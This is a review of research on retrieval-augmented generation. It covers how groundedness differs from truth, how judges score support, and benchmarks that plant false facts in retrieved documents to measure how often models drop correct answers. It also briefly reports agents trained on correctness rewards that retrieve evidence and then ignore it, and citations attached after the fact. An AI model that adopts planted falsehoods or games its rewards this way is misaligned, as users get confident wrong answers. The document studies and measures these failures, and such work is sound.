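# Faithfulness to retrieved evidence: when it helps language models and when it misleads them

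## What does it mean for a model to be grounded in its evidence?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model answers with those documents in its prompt. Organisations use RAG so that a model can answer from private files or recent news that its training text never contained, and so that readers can check the answer against a source. These benefits depend on the model actually using the documents, but using them can also mislead the model, because the search sometimes returns documents that are mistaken or irrelevant. How closely a model should keep to its documents therefore depends partly on the documents, and deciding this requires measuring the model's adherence to them separately from the truth of what it writes.

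Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that allows a computer to compare texts by subject. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and picks the passages that match it best. A second network, the generator, then writes an answer from the question and the passages. In one of their two versions the probability of an answer y to a question x is roughly

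p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages z. The factor p(z | x) is the weight that the search step gives a passage, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator writes y after reading it. A simpler form pastes the top few documents into one prompt and asks for one answer. Newer systems search repeatedly: as Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues describe in *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (2026), what the model has found so far shapes its next query or its decision to stop.

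In the formula, the generator's probabilities depend on both the passage and the network's own weights, which store facts from training. These stored facts, called parametric memory or simply the model's memory, are a second source of answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from passages would have scored zero on those questions. A model's closed-book accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly without any documents.

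### Support and truth

Groundedness, which many papers call faithfulness, is the share of an answer's claims that the supplied documents support. It does not measure whether those claims are true. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that "a model can be well grounded and still be wrong".

Suppose a model is asked what year the fictional Tarnhollow Bridge opened. The true year is 1931, and the search step can return any of three documents. A county history gives the year as 1931, a guidebook misprints it as 1913, and an engineering article describes the steelwork accurately but gives no date. The model may also have a date in memory, right or wrong.

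| Document supplied | Answer | Grounded? | Correct? | False about the world? | Lacks support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County history | 1931 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Guidebook | 1913 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Engineering article | 1931 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineering article | 1928 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns correspond to two meanings of "hallucination". A factual hallucination is a confident answer that is false. Many papers also use the word for an unsupported claim, which is a statement, true or false, that the supplied documents do not back. The guidebook's "1913" is a hallucination only in the factual sense, and the "1931" that the model recalls while reading about steelwork is one only because the documents do not support it.

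The number of hallucinations a study reports can depend heavily on what it means by "grounded". Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial RAG systems, one of them sold by CustomGPT.ai, the company behind the study. They collected one document for each of 1,000 factual questions and found that the collection did not contain the answer to 18 of them. Across three runs of those 18 questions, or 54 trials, Google's Gemini system answered 53 times, and 33 of those answers were correct. It therefore hallucinated 20 times if only false answers count, but 53 times if all unsupported answers do. Eighteen questions is a small sample, and a model's memory would presumably supply fewer correct answers about a company's private files than about public facts like these.

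Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, counts text as hallucinated only if neither the supplied documents nor the model's training data support it. By that definition, an answer of "1931" recalled from a training text would not be hallucinated, provided someone could find the text.

The three documents about the bridge also illustrate the main kinds of evidence. The county history is sufficient evidence, because it contains what the question needs. The engineering article is irrelevant evidence, because it does not answer the question, though it is true and looks related. The guidebook is misleading evidence, because it supports a wrong answer. A search that returns both the history and the guidebook supplies mixed evidence. Groundedness then does little to show which answer is right, because one document supports "1931" and the other supports "1913".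 Some experiments avoid this problem with curated retrieval, in which researchers choose or check the documents so that they contain the right answer. Noisy retrieval uses the documents as a search step returns them, and some of them are irrelevant, incomplete or wrong.

### Checking claims against the text

The usual way to measure groundedness is to split an answer into claims, check whether the evidence supports each one, and divide the number of supported claims by the total. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) gives the example of a question about the side effects of aspirin. The supplied passage mentions stomach irritation, bleeding and, at high doses, kidney problems. The answer repeats those and adds that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients. The passage supports three of the four claims, so the answer scores 75%, even though the fourth claim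 is also true.

A second language model, the judge, usually does the checking, and the score depends heavily on its instructions. Under the judge prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering over company documents, common knowledge counts as supported and partial support gets half credit. A judge that took the heart-attack claim for common knowledge would score the aspirin answer at 100%. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) fails a whole response if a single claim that needs grounding lacks it, so the same answer could score zero. Groundedness scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even when they are all percentages.

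The FACTS benchmark also averages the verdicts of three judge models, because models tend to favour their own outputs. It and its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), mark down responses that are fully grounded but fail to address the request. Otherwise, a model could score well by writing very little.

Many judges compare a claim with one passage at a time, so they would give no credit to a claim that needs several passages to support it. Suppose one document states that the Tarnhollow Bridge opened the year after the mill fire, and another dates the fire to 1930. Together they support an opening date of 1931, but neither does so alone. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) report this problem with a research assistant that searches a group's own papers. Their judge found support for 63% and 54% of the claims in the assistant's answers, depending on which of two Qwen models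 wrote them. They treat both figures as lower bounds and attribute most of the remainder to claims that combine several passages. They may be right, but their evidence is that a separate test found no invented references to papers in the collection, and a claim can lack support without citing an invented reference.

Stolfo's study has the same limit, since it requires one document to support an entire sentence, even though two of its three question sets call for reasoning across several facts. The judge prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) partly addresses this with a separate flag for claims that several documents support together but none supports alone.

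Judges also make ordinary mistakes. Fischer and colleagues compared their judge with human annotations, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of supported from unsupported text. The judge scored 0.95 on question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 on the two other kinds of writing they tried. A faulty record of the evidence can distort results as much as a faulty judge. In an earlier run, their logs left out some of the passages the assistant had read, and the assistant showed no advantage in groundedness over plain retrieval. The advantage returned when they repeated the measurement with complete logs.

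### Changing the documents

Even a perfect judge could not tell where an answer came from, because a model can give the same answer from a document or from memory. With a county history in its prompt, for example, a model may write "1931" because the history gives that year or because it recalls the year from training. Context reliance is how strongly a model's answers change when the supplied documents change. It is a disposition of the model, so one answer to one document cannot reveal it. Accuracy tests have the same limitation. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) notes that existing geographic tests cannot distinguish a model that uses the supplied text from one that ignores it and happens to be right.

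A citation does not show that the model used the cited document. A model can answer from memory that the capital of Germany is Berlin and then attach a document that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They call a citation "faithful" only if its document both supports the statement and causally influenced it, which is a stricter requirement than groundedness.

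To look for post-rationalization, researchers took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 2024 model built for RAG, pasted each phrase into another document, and ran the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if the model had rated it relevant but never cited it. This suggests that the model often chose citations by matching words. It is weaker evidence about where the answers came from, and it concerns only one model.

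Commey recommends an easier check, which is to compare a model's answers with and without retrieval. Identical answers may mean that the model ignores its documents, but we would also expect them from a model that uses them whenever the documents agree with its memory. The check can therefore only raise a suspicion, and telling the two cases apart requires documents that contradict the model's memory.

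Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, test whether models' answers to questions about scientific papers depend on the evidence. They change the one fact that determines the answer, update every mention that depends on it, and leave the rest of the paper alone. They also prepare a paraphrase, a copy with the key evidence deleted, and a copy with irrelevant text inserted. These controls help distinguish models that follow evidence from unstable ones that change their answers even after a paraphrase. The study's main measure, evidence bypass, is how often a model gives the same answer after the edit, among questions it answered correctly from the original paper. The rate was 20.1% for a small Qwen model. In those cases, the original paper supported the answer, but the answer did not depend on that evidence.

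The same model then went through further training by on-policy distillation, in which a larger model corrects the smaller one's own attempts word by word. Accuracy on the original papers rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, but bypass also rose, to 35.8%, and accuracy on the edited papers fell from 44.5% to 39.2%. Anyone who had tested only on the original papers would have recorded an improvement. Xu and colleagues explain that, in general, when each question comes with a single document, a model that responds to evidence can behave identically on every example to one that doesn't.

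There are other ways of prising document and memory apart. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which stores documents in small sets of added weights where RAG would put them in the prompt, uses several:

- two copies of a passage that differ in one fact, each with a different made-up value;
- passages about invented people and places, on which memory has nothing to offer;
- passages edited to contradict something the model answers correctly unaided;
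- a passage swapped for one that belongs to another question.

A test that uses invented documents can mislead if they are harder to read than the real ones. *MemoReason* (2026) addresses this by producing factual and fictitious documents from the same templates, which keeps the structure of the text and the logic of the question fixed. Models also often give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer shows reliance on the document only if answers change more often than they do when the same prompt is repeated.

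Comparing a model's answer with its closed-book answer can show whether the documents helped or hurt. A harmful override is a correct closed-book answer that becomes wrong once the model sees the documents, and a beneficial correction is a wrong one that becomes right. Zhou and colleagues' misleading rate counts only harmful overrides in which the model adopts the false answer planted in the text. High context reliance makes both kinds of change more likely, so judging whether it is good or bad requires knowing something about the documents.

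Removing the evidence tests whether a model abstains, or declines to answer, for example by saying that the documents do not contain the information. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 39 models each question twice, once with a sufficient text and once with a text that lacked the key fact. They define over-answering as the share of questions a model answers when the text is insufficient, and over-abstention as the share it declines when the text is sufficient. Most of the models lean towards over-answering. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for instance, answered 23% of the questions it should have declined and declined 7% of those it should have answered.

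Some over-answers are correct, but Zhang and colleagues still count them as faults because the answers come from the model's memory. In the bridge example, a model given only the engineering article should decline to answer under their standard, while a test of factual accuracy would give "1931" full marks. The right standard depends on whether the user wanted to know what the files contain or what year the bridge opened.

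## How much does following the evidence help when the evidence is good?

The most direct way to measure the benefit is to ask a model the same questions twice, once from memory and once with documents that contain the answers. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, did this with questions about financial regulation in Mexico, such as legal deadlines and monetary thresholds. Their search step found official text for 135 questions, with up to three passages for each. AI agents checked whether the passages contained every fact that the reference answer needed, and found that they did for 98 questions. On those 98, all eleven models they tested scored between 97% and 100%.

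Ten of the models also answered the same 98 questions without the passages and scored 16% to 36%. The passages raised their scores by 63 to 81 percentage points.

The regulations are public, so the models could have answered from memory, but their closed-book scores rule this out as the main explanation. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, answered 24 of the 98 questions correctly without the passages and all 98 with them, so at least 74 of its correct answers depended on the text. Across the ten models, adding the passages corrected 705 wrong or missing answers and made none of the 269 right answers wrong.

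The closed-book prompt let the models decline to answer, while the prompt with passages required an answer, so some of the low closed-book scores could come from models declining questions they could have answered. Hu and colleagues compared the two instructions on 56 other questions for which the search had found nothing. Eight of the ten models scored about the same either way, and the other two scored 11 and 13 points higher when they had to answer. These differences are much too small to explain a gap of 63 points or more.

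I trust the size of the gap more than the near-perfect scores, because the agents that checked the passages could see two of the models' answers.

They may have been more likely to call a passage insufficient when a model had failed on it. Without that filter, the same two models still answered 86% of all 135 questions correctly. The gap also depends on how much a model has memorised. In a different set-up, where they could decline to answer, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 answered 54 and 65 of the 98 questions from memory, so good passages could help less. Good passages should still help a lot with private files, which no model has memorised.

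These questions need only a short stretch of text, but good evidence also helps with harder ones. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark of complex questions that models answer by searching a document collection. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of them with a basic keyword search and 93.5% when researchers put all the relevant documents in its prompt. The baseline here is poor retrieval, not memory, but the gap suggests that GPT-4.1 failed mostly because it did not find the right documents. Qwen3-32B reached 83.3% with the relevant documents, and some of its errors occurred because the documents were too long for its prompt.

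### False claims and checkable answers

Good evidence can also reduce false statements in longer answers. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about a German guideline on oral cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. A judge model compared each answer with a reference answer drawn from the guideline and flagged answers that invented specifics or contradicted the reference or established knowledge, which is close to factual hallucination. The share of flagged answers fell from 42% without the passages to 4% with them.

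| Model | Accuracy, without → with passages | Answers with a hallucination | Citation groundedness with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% | 89% |

Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because both models already scored above 4. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points and GPT-5 gained 0.64, so strong models can benefit too.

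The passages also shortened the answers, from 484 words on average to 264, and a shorter answer gives fewer chances for a false claim. The fall in hallucination remained after a statistical adjustment for length. A harder problem is that the judge may have recognised which answers used the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues had removed the citations to prevent this, but human experts still guessed which answers used it 98.5% of the time. Agreement with those experts was the main evidence that the judge was reliable.

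For this reason, the study puts most weight on measures that need no judge. One is citation groundedness, which uses the search logs to check whether an answer cites a place in the guideline that the retrieved passages contain. It rose from 0% without passages to between 51% and 89% with them. The starting figure had to be zero, because a model without passages cannot cite a location in them. Vollmer and colleagues therefore warn that groundedness shows that a reader can trace and check an answer, but is not independent proof that the answer is more accurate. The measures that best avoid the judge's possible bias are thus the least informative about accuracy. In the table, GPT-5 had the highest citation groundedness and the smallest gain in accuracy, while Qwen3 had the lowest groundedness and the second-largest gain.

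The researchers also simulated perfect retrieval by giving DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline directly, and it scored 4.96 with no hallucinations. Ordinary retrieval had raised its score by 0.36 points, compared with 0.88 for perfect retrieval, even though the search found 92% of the reference sections. Vollmer and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to both the search and the model's use of the retrieved text. The test covered only one model and 50 questions, so the exact split is uncertain, but it suggests that finding the right section does not guarantee its full benefit.

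### When only some of the evidence is good

Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice questions. An automated system searched Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed reference site, and wrote a report on the evidence for and against each option. Every model received the same reports. A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant for only 48 questions, or 46%.

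Average accuracy rose from 67% to 75% over all the questions, and from 68% to 81% on the 48 with relevant material. These figures imply a gain g on the other 56 questions:

104 × 8 = 48 × 13 + 56 × g, so g ≈ 3.7 points.

Another figure in the study supports this estimate. Correct answers to questions without relevant material made up 37.4% of all answers, so the models got about 70% of those 56 questions right. Without the reports, they got about 66% right.

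So the models gained about 4 points even where the radiologist had rejected the material, and Wind and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to noise. That conclusion may be too strong. The radiologist rejected any material with incorrect or off-topic content, so some of the 56 reports probably also contained useful evidence. If the gain came from that evidence, it shows little about how models perform when all the material is useless.

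Average accuracy can also rise while some answers get worse. The reports turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14.3% of cases, but accuracy rose by only 8 points, so roughly 6% of answers must have gone from right to wrong. For DeepSeek-R1, answers that went from right to wrong outnumbered those that went from wrong to right by eight to six. Some of these losses may have occurred on questions with relevant material, since a model can misread a good report.

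Models that knew less gained more. Ministral-8B, a small model, improved from 47% to 66%, while OpenAI's o3 went from 86% to 88%. A radiologist who answered the questions unaided and then with the same reports improved from 51% to 68%, which suggests that the reports contained information useful to people as well as language models.

### Training a model to stay closer to the evidence

The experiments so far change the documents and leave the model alone. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, instead trained models to keep closer to evidence that they already had. The models read the records of intensive-care patients, without the sections that summarise the diagnosis, and listed likely heart conditions with reasons. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Here the score rewarded correct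 diagnoses, valid formatting and, with double weight, grounding in the record. A separate network measured grounding by comparing the model's reasoning with different parts of the record:

grounding = P(the text supports the reasoning) − P(the text contradicts it).

For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The share that were wrong and contradicted by the record fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. To separate the effects of the rewards, Tamo and colleagues also trained models without the grounding reward. In the table below, accuracy is an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's top three diagnoses that are right with the share of the patient's true diagnoses they cover. Grounding is averaged over the parts of the record and multiplied by 100.

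| Model | Measure | Before training | Without grounding reward | With grounding reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy | 37.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| | Grounding | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Accuracy | 44.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| | Grounding | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Accuracy | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| | Grounding | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

The full training improved both accuracy and grounding in all three models, but the gain in accuracy came from rewarding correct answers. Adding the grounding reward lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points, which was more than half of the gain for each Gemma model. Tamo and colleagues consider this a minor loss in exchange for better-supported diagnoses, and it may be minor when a doctor has to check the reasoning.

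They also trained models on grounding alone, teaching them to prefer the better-grounded of two answers whether or not it was correct. Llama-3.2-3B's grounding rose from 45.3 to 62.4, but its accuracy rose only from 37.0 to 38.7. The preferred answers often came from other models, so this did not test grounding in isolation, but the result is consistent with the table. Accuracy probably rose so little because a patient's record can support the reasoning behind several diagnoses, including wrong ones, so following the record more closely does not always lead to the right one.

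Results on American bar exam questions were similar. Llama-3.1-8B received a legal passage that supported the right answer. After training, the passage clearly supported 68% of the model's correct answers, up from 33%. Accuracy rose from 57% to 61%, well within the margin of error.

Rewarding only correct answers raised grounding slightly in the heart study, but *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that models that run their own searches can learn from such rewards to retrieve evidence and then ignore it.

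### Discerning and credulous models

Suppose one model weighs each document against what it knows, and another copies whatever it reads. Given the county history, both answer that the Tarnhollow Bridge opened in 1931. They would also score alike on Hu and colleagues' 98 questions and on Vollmer and colleagues' questions with perfect retrieval, because the reference answers in both sets agree with the text the models read. The grounding reward in EvidenceRL would not distinguish them either, because it does not check whether the evidence is correct, as Tamo and colleagues acknowledge.

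Models that score about the same on good evidence can behave quite differently on worse evidence. Nine of the models in Hu and colleagues' study all scored at least 97% when the passages were sufficient. Hu and colleagues also examined these models' answers to 35 questions whose passages lacked some or all of the necessary facts. In 38% of those answers, the model claimed that the text supported something it did not contain. Claude Sonnet 5 did this 7 times, while the other eight models averaged about 14 times each. A language model labeled these answers and no person checked the labels, so the 38% and the counts are rough.

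Shared evidence can also lead many models to the same mistake. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), the radiology group gave 34 models identical reports on 169 questions. The average share of models that answered correctly rose from 74% to 81%. Agreement among the models increased on 95 questions where the majority answer was correct and on 11 where it was wrong. Conditions were fairly favourable because the reports drew on a curated reference site. To measure how readily a model adopts errors from its documents, researchers have to supply documents that support wrong answers.

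## How often does wrong evidence replace a right answer?

Zhou and colleagues built RAG-Stress to measure this. For each question, they prepared two versions of a document that differ in a single assertion. The original supports the correct answer, and the edited version supports one specific wrong answer of the same type, which they call the foil. For the Tarnhollow Bridge, the original could be the county history, which gives the date as 1931, and the edited version would change the date to 1913.

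Each model first answered the questions without any documents. The misleading rate is the share of its right answers at this stage that gave way to the foil once it read the edited document:

MR = (1 / |K|) · Σ 1[answer matches the foil and not the correct answer]

Here K is the set of questions the model answered correctly from memory, |K| is its size, and the sum runs over every question in K. The term 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the model answers "1931", the correct year, from memory and "1913" after reading the edited history, the question adds one to the sum. If it answered "1928" from memory, the question is not in K, because that answer was already wrong.

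The models worked under two instructions. The strict one told them to use the documents as the primary source of truth, even if the documents seemed mistaken. The soft one told them to prefer their own knowledge where the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems: seven large commercial models, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents, which are models trained by reinforcement learning to run their own searches. The researchers switched off live search and chose the documents that every system read. The strict instruction produced a higher misleading rate for every system on all three general-knowledge datasets. Averaged over the systems, the difference was between 10.9 and 13.5 percentage points.

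The table gives results for one of these datasets, TriviaQA, and for medical exam questions in English and Chinese. It also shows how the strict instruction changed accuracy when the models read the unedited documents.

| Systems | Measure | TriviaQA | Medical, English | Medical, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | Misleading rate, soft → strict | 9.8% → 21.9% | 11.1% → 24.0% | 10.8% → 23.1% |
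| | Change in accuracy on unedited documents (points) | −0.1 | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| Small open models | Misleading rate, soft → strict | 24.5% → 37.0% | 23.4% → 40.3% | 26.7% → 44.9% |
| | Change in accuracy on unedited documents (points) | +0.5 | +0.7 | +3.2 |
| Search agents | Misleading rate, soft → strict | 37.5% → 48.0% | 40.1% → 49.9% | 41.8% → 51.1% |
| | Change in accuracy on unedited documents (points) | −0.2 | +0.1 | +5.4 |

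Claude Opus 4.6 resisted wrong evidence best on TriviaQA, with a misleading rate of 6% under the soft instruction and 16% under the strict one. GPT-5.6's rate rose from 8% to 20%. So even strong models gave up a substantial share of their right answers when told to trust the text.

The search agents gave up over a third of their right answers even when the instruction allowed them to disagree with the text. On TriviaQA, they did so about as often under this soft instruction as the small open models did under the strict one. Training a model to search may also make it more likely to accept what it finds, but the agents differ from the other systems in other ways, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after this training.

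The false statement's position also affected how often it misled models. Under the strict instruction, the average misleading rate on TriviaQA was 37% when the statement came at the end of the passage, 30% in the middle and 31% at the beginning. In a follow-up with 300 questions and two models, the rate was again higher at the end than in the middle, by about 10 points.

### What the strict instruction gains

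On TriviaQA, the strict instruction did not offset its higher misleading rate by making models better at using good documents. Each group's average accuracy on the unedited documents changed by half a percentage point or less, even though the small open models were at only about 78% and had plenty of room to improve.

The medical results are more mixed. The strict instruction raised the misleading rate for all fifteen systems in both languages, but it also raised average accuracy on the unedited documents, by about 1 point in English and 3 points in Chinese. Changes in accuracy for individual systems ranged from a 4.3-point loss to a 9.6-point gain. Some of this variation is probably noise. On TriviaQA, for example, Kimi-K3's accuracy under the strict instruction varied by almost 9 points when only the answer's position in the passage changed. Still, accuracy was higher with the strict instruction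 in 21 of the 30 medical comparisons, so it may help somewhat on questions like these.

Accuracy on the unedited documents mixes questions the model could already answer with questions it could not, so Zhou and colleagues also audited two small models on 500 TriviaQA questions, measuring harmful override and beneficial correction separately. They counted only switches to the foil as harmful override, and they used the unedited documents to test for beneficial correction.

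| Model | Harmful override, soft → strict | Beneficial correction, soft → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.5% → 64.5% | 72.4% → 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 63.8% | 72.9% → 73.0% |

The increases in harmful override are well outside the margin of error, but the changes in beneficial correction are not, and their 95% intervals extend to a gain of at most about 2 points. The strict instruction may have added few corrections because the models already accepted most of them under the soft instruction. If so, it would have mattered mainly when a model strongly favored an answer that contradicted the document, and on these questions such answers were often right.

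Lucky guesses among the right answers in K, which a model might have changed anyway, are unlikely to explain the main result. In the audit, the same models gave the foil in at most 0.3% of cases when they read the unedited documents, so the edits produced the foil. Flawed edits don't explain the result either. Annotators checked 1,000 of the edited passages and found 88% sound on every criterion, and the gap between the instructions was slightly larger on those passages than on the full sample.

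The audit shows that the absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up. Llama-3-8B's misleading rate under the strict instruction was 38% in the main TriviaQA test and 65% in the audit, which used different questions, compressed versions of the models and another way of assembling the documents. The gap between the two instructions was much steadier, at 12 points in the main test and 14 in the audit. Zhou and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence that strict instructions raise the misleading rate than they have for any particular rate.

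Their design also leaves several questions open:

- Every misleading rate assumes that a false document has already reached the model. The experiments do not measure how often a real search returns one.
- Each model has its own set K. A model that knows little keeps mostly easy questions, so comparisons between models are rough.
- Harmful override and beneficial correction come from different questions, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net effect of an instruction.
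- The results describe what models write. They do not show whether a model lost track of the fact it had recalled or set it aside because of the instruction.

### Resisting errors without refusing corrections

A model that ignored its documents would never be misled by them, but it would also never use them to correct its own mistakes. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models, now old, for both problems. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, and paired each with a text that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the text, with changes ranging from slight to absurd.

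| Model | Followed a wrong document over its own right answer | Followed a right document over its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore become harder to mislead without rejecting more correct documents, which means context reliance is not a single quantity that applies equally to all documents.

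(Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 16% for Claude Opus and 30% for GPT-4o. These figures are half of those in the table, which is what one would get by dividing the same errors by all the conflicts, with right and wrong documents in equal numbers.)

The models seem to have used two clues to decide which documents to reject. One was the size of the error. The further a value was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. If the right answer was "Bob Green", a slight change might be "Rob Greene" and an absurd one "Blob Lawnface". The models were therefore most vulnerable to small errors, which a human reader is also likely to miss.

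Models also followed the document more often when they were less confident in their closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the words in that answer. The strength of this relationship varied by subject. Where it was strongest, the rate of following the document was 4.5 percentage points lower when confidence was 10 points higher. This fits the audit in RAG-Stress, since a model that already defers to documents when it is unsure will accept most corrections without a strict instruction.

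Wu and colleagues then used confidence to choose between a model's closed-book answer and its answer with the document. They ranked each answer's probability against the model's other answers of the same kind and kept the answer that ranked higher. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 62% to 75% on questions where only the closed-book answer or only the document was right. The share of these questions on which it wrongly followed the document fell from 30% to 11%, while the share on which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2% to 9%. Wrong documents were as common as right ones in this test. In a collection with few wrong documents, the method could easily cause more errors by rejecting right documents than it prevents by rejecting wrong ones.

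GPT-4 followed the documents less often when the prompt asked it to use its "reasonable judgment" than when the prompt demanded strict adherence, especially if it was confident in its own answer.

### When true and false documents arrive together

A search usually returns several documents, and a false one may have less influence when others appear alongside it. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding four related texts to each prompt. GPT-4o then followed the false document over its own right answer 38% of the time, down from 58%, and followed right documents 87% of the time, down from 90%. Claude Opus gained less, because its rate of following false documents fell by 5 points while its rate of following right ones fell by 12. The extra texts seem to have reduced the influence of both kinds of document.

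The additional documents can also be false. Yigit-Sert (*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, 2026) gave GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-8B three passages per question and varied how many were false. The 100 questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. From memory, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 49. The table shows how often those right answers became wrong.

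| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 42% |
| 1 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 46% | 58% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% |

Both models lost about 56% of their right answers when given three false passages, but they lost about 40% even with no false passages. The false passages therefore added only 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for LLaMA-3.1.

Yigit-Sert picked the "clean" passages from Wikipedia by keyword search and did not check that they contained the answer, which probably explains the high starting rate. Many of the losses may also have been cautious non-answers. Yigit-Sert rated the confidence of each wrong answer from 0 for hedged to 2 for assertive, and found that GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with none. Since the scale stops at 2, the average must have been at most 0.4 with no false passages and at least 1.6 with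 three, so most wrong answers must have been hedged in the first case and assertive in the second. False evidence therefore did more damage than the override rates alone indicate, because it also replaced hedged failures with assertive false answers.

The test used 100 questions and two models from 2024, so the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret. The prompt also told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. When all the passages were false, the models may have detected no conflict.

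All of these tests used text that researchers had altered or written. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used misleading text from real Reddit posts. Its benchmark, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, verdicts on them from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and about 16,000 related posts. Eight models had to classify each claim as true or false. The prompts included a warning that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong.

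| Evidence | Average accuracy of the eight models | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 75% | 67% | 64% |
| The post that best matched the claim | 62% | 70% | 65% | 63% |
| The five posts that best matched | 60% | 69% | 66% | 63% |
| Only misleading posts | 36% | 36% | 46% | 33% |

Every model did worse with ordinary search results than with no evidence. The average loss was only 3 to 5 points, because most of the posts were not misleading. A single retrieved post was misleading for 21% of the claims, and a set of five contained at least one misleading post for 45%. Irrelevant posts made up almost three-quarters of the collection, so they may also have caused part of the loss.

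When the models saw only misleading posts, all eight scored below 50%, the level expected from guessing. Zeng and colleagues called a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after seeing it, which partly explains why similar models scored low. The result is not entirely circular, since Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 mostly agreed with GPT-4's labels, and models from several other developers failed on the same posts. But it applies to the posts that are hardest for language models, not to typical political misinformation. The test also measures overall accuracy, so it does not show how many right answers the posts replaced.

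In a comparison on 64 claims, two people with little knowledge of politics became more accurate when they read the posts, while two experts stayed about the same. This suggests that the posts contained useful information that the models failed to extract, but four people are too few to show much about how humans compare with models.

### Claims that a model cannot check from memory

In the experiments so far, the models could often have detected a false statement by checking it against what they had learned in training. Many documents contain claims that training doesn't cover, such as whether a particular order fits a customer's budget. The model then has no right answer of its own for the document to replace, and it has to judge whether the source is believable.

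Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, tested this with recent frontier models on 100 synthetic sales calls from the CRMArena-Pro benchmark. A model read each transcript and decided whether the deal could go ahead. In 31 cases, the sales representative claimed that the deal met the customer's budget or deadline, but the company's price list or installation policy showed that it did not. Seven models accepted the false claim in 87% to 97% of these cases. Claude Fable 5.1 accepted 29 of the 31, and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 28.

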